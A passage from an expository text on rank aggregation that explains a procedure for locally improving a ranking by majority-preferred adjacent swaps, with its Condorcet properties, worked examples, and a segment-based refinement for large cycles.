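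4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is complete.

In the finished list, no majority prefers a candidate to the one directly above it. The Condorcet criterion, the majority principle and the extended Condorcet criterion all follow from this fact alone, as with Kemeny's rule. The repaired list therefore resists spam in search results in the same way as a Kemeny ranking. *Rank aggregation basics* (2010) points out that the result is unique for a given starting order, because each new candidate can go in only one place.

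In the eleven-voter case, the procedure starts from the footrule median, bca. It keeps b above c, then moves a above both because a beats each by 6 votes to 5, and returns the Kemeny ranking, abc.

The procedure exchanges two adjacent candidates only when a majority prefers the new order, so the total distance never rises and the result keeps the starting ranking's approximation factor. For the same reason, it never reverses a unanimous preference that the starting ranking respected. But it may not restore one that the starting ranking violated. Suppose the ballots are abcd, cdab and dabc, and the starting ranking is bcda. Majorities prefer b to c, c to d and d to a, so the procedure makes no exchanges. The result still ranks b above a, although all three voters prefer a to b. Its total distance is 10, while that of the Kemeny ranking, dabc, is 6.

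The starting point therefore matters, and the best ballot is a good choice because it respects every unanimous preference and the procedure adds the extended Condorcet criterion. The majority-ballot property also holds, since a ranking submitted by more than half of the voters is the best ballot and the procedure leaves it unchanged. For three search engines, the total distance to the ballots is at most a third above the minimum.

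Within a large cycle, however, many orders can pass the neighbour check. In the cycle of six skaters from 2002, 31 of the 720 orders pass, but only four are Kemeny rankings. Phung and Hamel divide the list into segments of a chosen length, find the best order within each, and repeat this with the segments shifted by half their length. Every such segment of a Kemeny ranking is already in its best order, so longer segments rule out more of the wrong rankings, but they also take longer to solve.
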